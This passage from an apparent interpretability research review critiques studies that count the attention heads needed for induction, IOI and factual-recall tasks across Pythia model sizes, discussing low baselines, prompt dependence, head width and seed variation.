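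Pythia-160M most likely has induction heads, but a single repeated pair is often too weak a cue. Venkatesh's figure of "more than 20" heads for this model can't be used as a circuit size, because the model performed no better than chance to begin with. The claim that induction spreads over more heads as Pythia grows therefore rests on two models, with counts of 22 and 28.

### Removal counts on IOI and factual recall

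IOI doesn't show the same increase. Venkatesh had to remove five heads in Pythia-160M, two in Pythia-1.4B and three in Pythia-6.9B. The IOI circuit contains induction heads, but the task fails if any necessary step is disabled, and in Pythia-1.4B removing two heads at another step may be enough.

The removed heads may include S-inhibition heads, though Venkatesh didn't test the heads' roles. The most important head is in layer 8 in Pythia-160M and layer 12 in Pythia-1.4B. GPT-2 small and medium have the same numbers of layers as these two models, respectively, and their S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 to 8 and 12 to 13.

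These counts come from models that barely preferred the right name. Their logit differences before ablation were 0.29, 0.41 and 0.55, compared with 3.56 for GPT-2 small in the original study and 4.00 for Pythia-1B in Xu's later study. At 0.29, the right name is about 1.3 times as probable as the wrong one, and a drop of 0.23 counts as 80% damage. A few heads could easily cause such a drop without being essential to a model that answers confidently. Venkatesh also used a different collection of IOI sentences and scored each head on only 20 of them. The low baselines need an explanation before anyone compares these counts with those from other studies.

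The factual recall results show how much a removal count can depend on the prompts. Venkatesh tested the models on facts such as the capital of France, first using all the facts each model knew and then only the 84 that all three Pythia models knew.

| Model | Total heads | Removals, all facts the model knew | Removals, shared facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 36 | 50 |
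| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 4 | 93 |

On the facts that each model answered correctly, the number of heads that must be removed falls sharply with size. On the shared facts, it falls and then rises again. In Pythia-6.9B, an 80% drop in accuracy takes 4 removals on the first set and 93 on the shared facts. The shared facts are presumably easier, so the model may be confident enough in its answers to stay correct after losing dozens of heads. The removal count therefore partly measures confidence, which can differ between model sizes even if the circuit is the same.

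### Parameters and available heads

Most of these comparisons order models by parameter count, which is a poor guide to how many heads they have. Pythia-1B, for example, has fewer heads than Pythia-410M. Xu offers a role count that helps to separate the two. For each model, Xu measured how strongly heads attend to random positions and used the 99th percentile as a noise level. The share of heads whose attention to the induction target exceeds this level gives the following counts:

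| Model | Total heads | Heads above the noise level | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 26 | 18.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 71 | 18.5% |
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 33 | 25.8% |

The count is highest in Pythia-410M, which has the most heads of the three models, although Pythia-1B has more parameters. Under the stricter threshold, Pythia-410M still has more heads than Pythia-1B, 11 compared with 3. Three models are too few to establish a rule, and many heads that barely exceed the noise level probably contribute little to induction. But someone who tested only Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B could conclude that induction circuits shrink as models grow.

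Xu proposes that 17 to 19% of heads do identifiable specialised work in models with 124 to 410 million parameters. In the main calculation, Xu ranks the heads by how much their output varies with the content of the text, then counts how many of the top 30 out of 144, or the top 80 out of 384, have a recognisable attention pattern. Both cut-offs are 21% of the heads, so the result can't exceed 21% and will be close to that whenever most of the top heads have a recognisable pattern. The noise-level method avoids this problem, but it gives 25.8% for Pythia-1B and only 4.7% for OLMo-1B.

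Head counts are also hard to compare because the heads in Pythia-1B are four times as wide as those in Pythia-410M. The 3 induction heads in Pythia-1B have a total width of 768, close to the 704 of the 11 in Pythia-410M. This may be a coincidence, since a different threshold for identifying induction heads would change both totals, but one wide head could plausibly do the work of several narrow ones.

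The number of heads needed for a task also varies between seeds, which adds to the uncertainty. Among models as large as GPT-2 small, He and colleagues found that the number needed for IOI can differ by one or two. Xu reports a larger difference on a simpler task, in which six models with 51 million parameters, identical except for the seed, learned to retrieve a code word from a children's story. In one model, ablating four heads in the first layer lowered accuracy from 84% to 15%, while ablating every head in the last two layers made little difference. In another, ablating either four heads in the first layer or four in the last two layers roughly halved the accuracy, so this model relied on about twice as many heads.

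Pythia allows a cleaner test than any of these studies attempted, because it has two pairs of models with the same number of layers and heads (410M and 1.4B, and 2.8B and 6.9B). If models need more heads per role as their parameters increase, the larger model in each pair should have more name movers at the same threshold. If the count depends on the number of available heads, both models should have about the same number of name movers. Tigges and colleagues have already scored heads in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, so they could make the first comparison without new experiments. However, heads in Pythia-1.4B are twice as wide as those in Pythia-410M, and any difference in the counts would have to exceed the variation between seeds.
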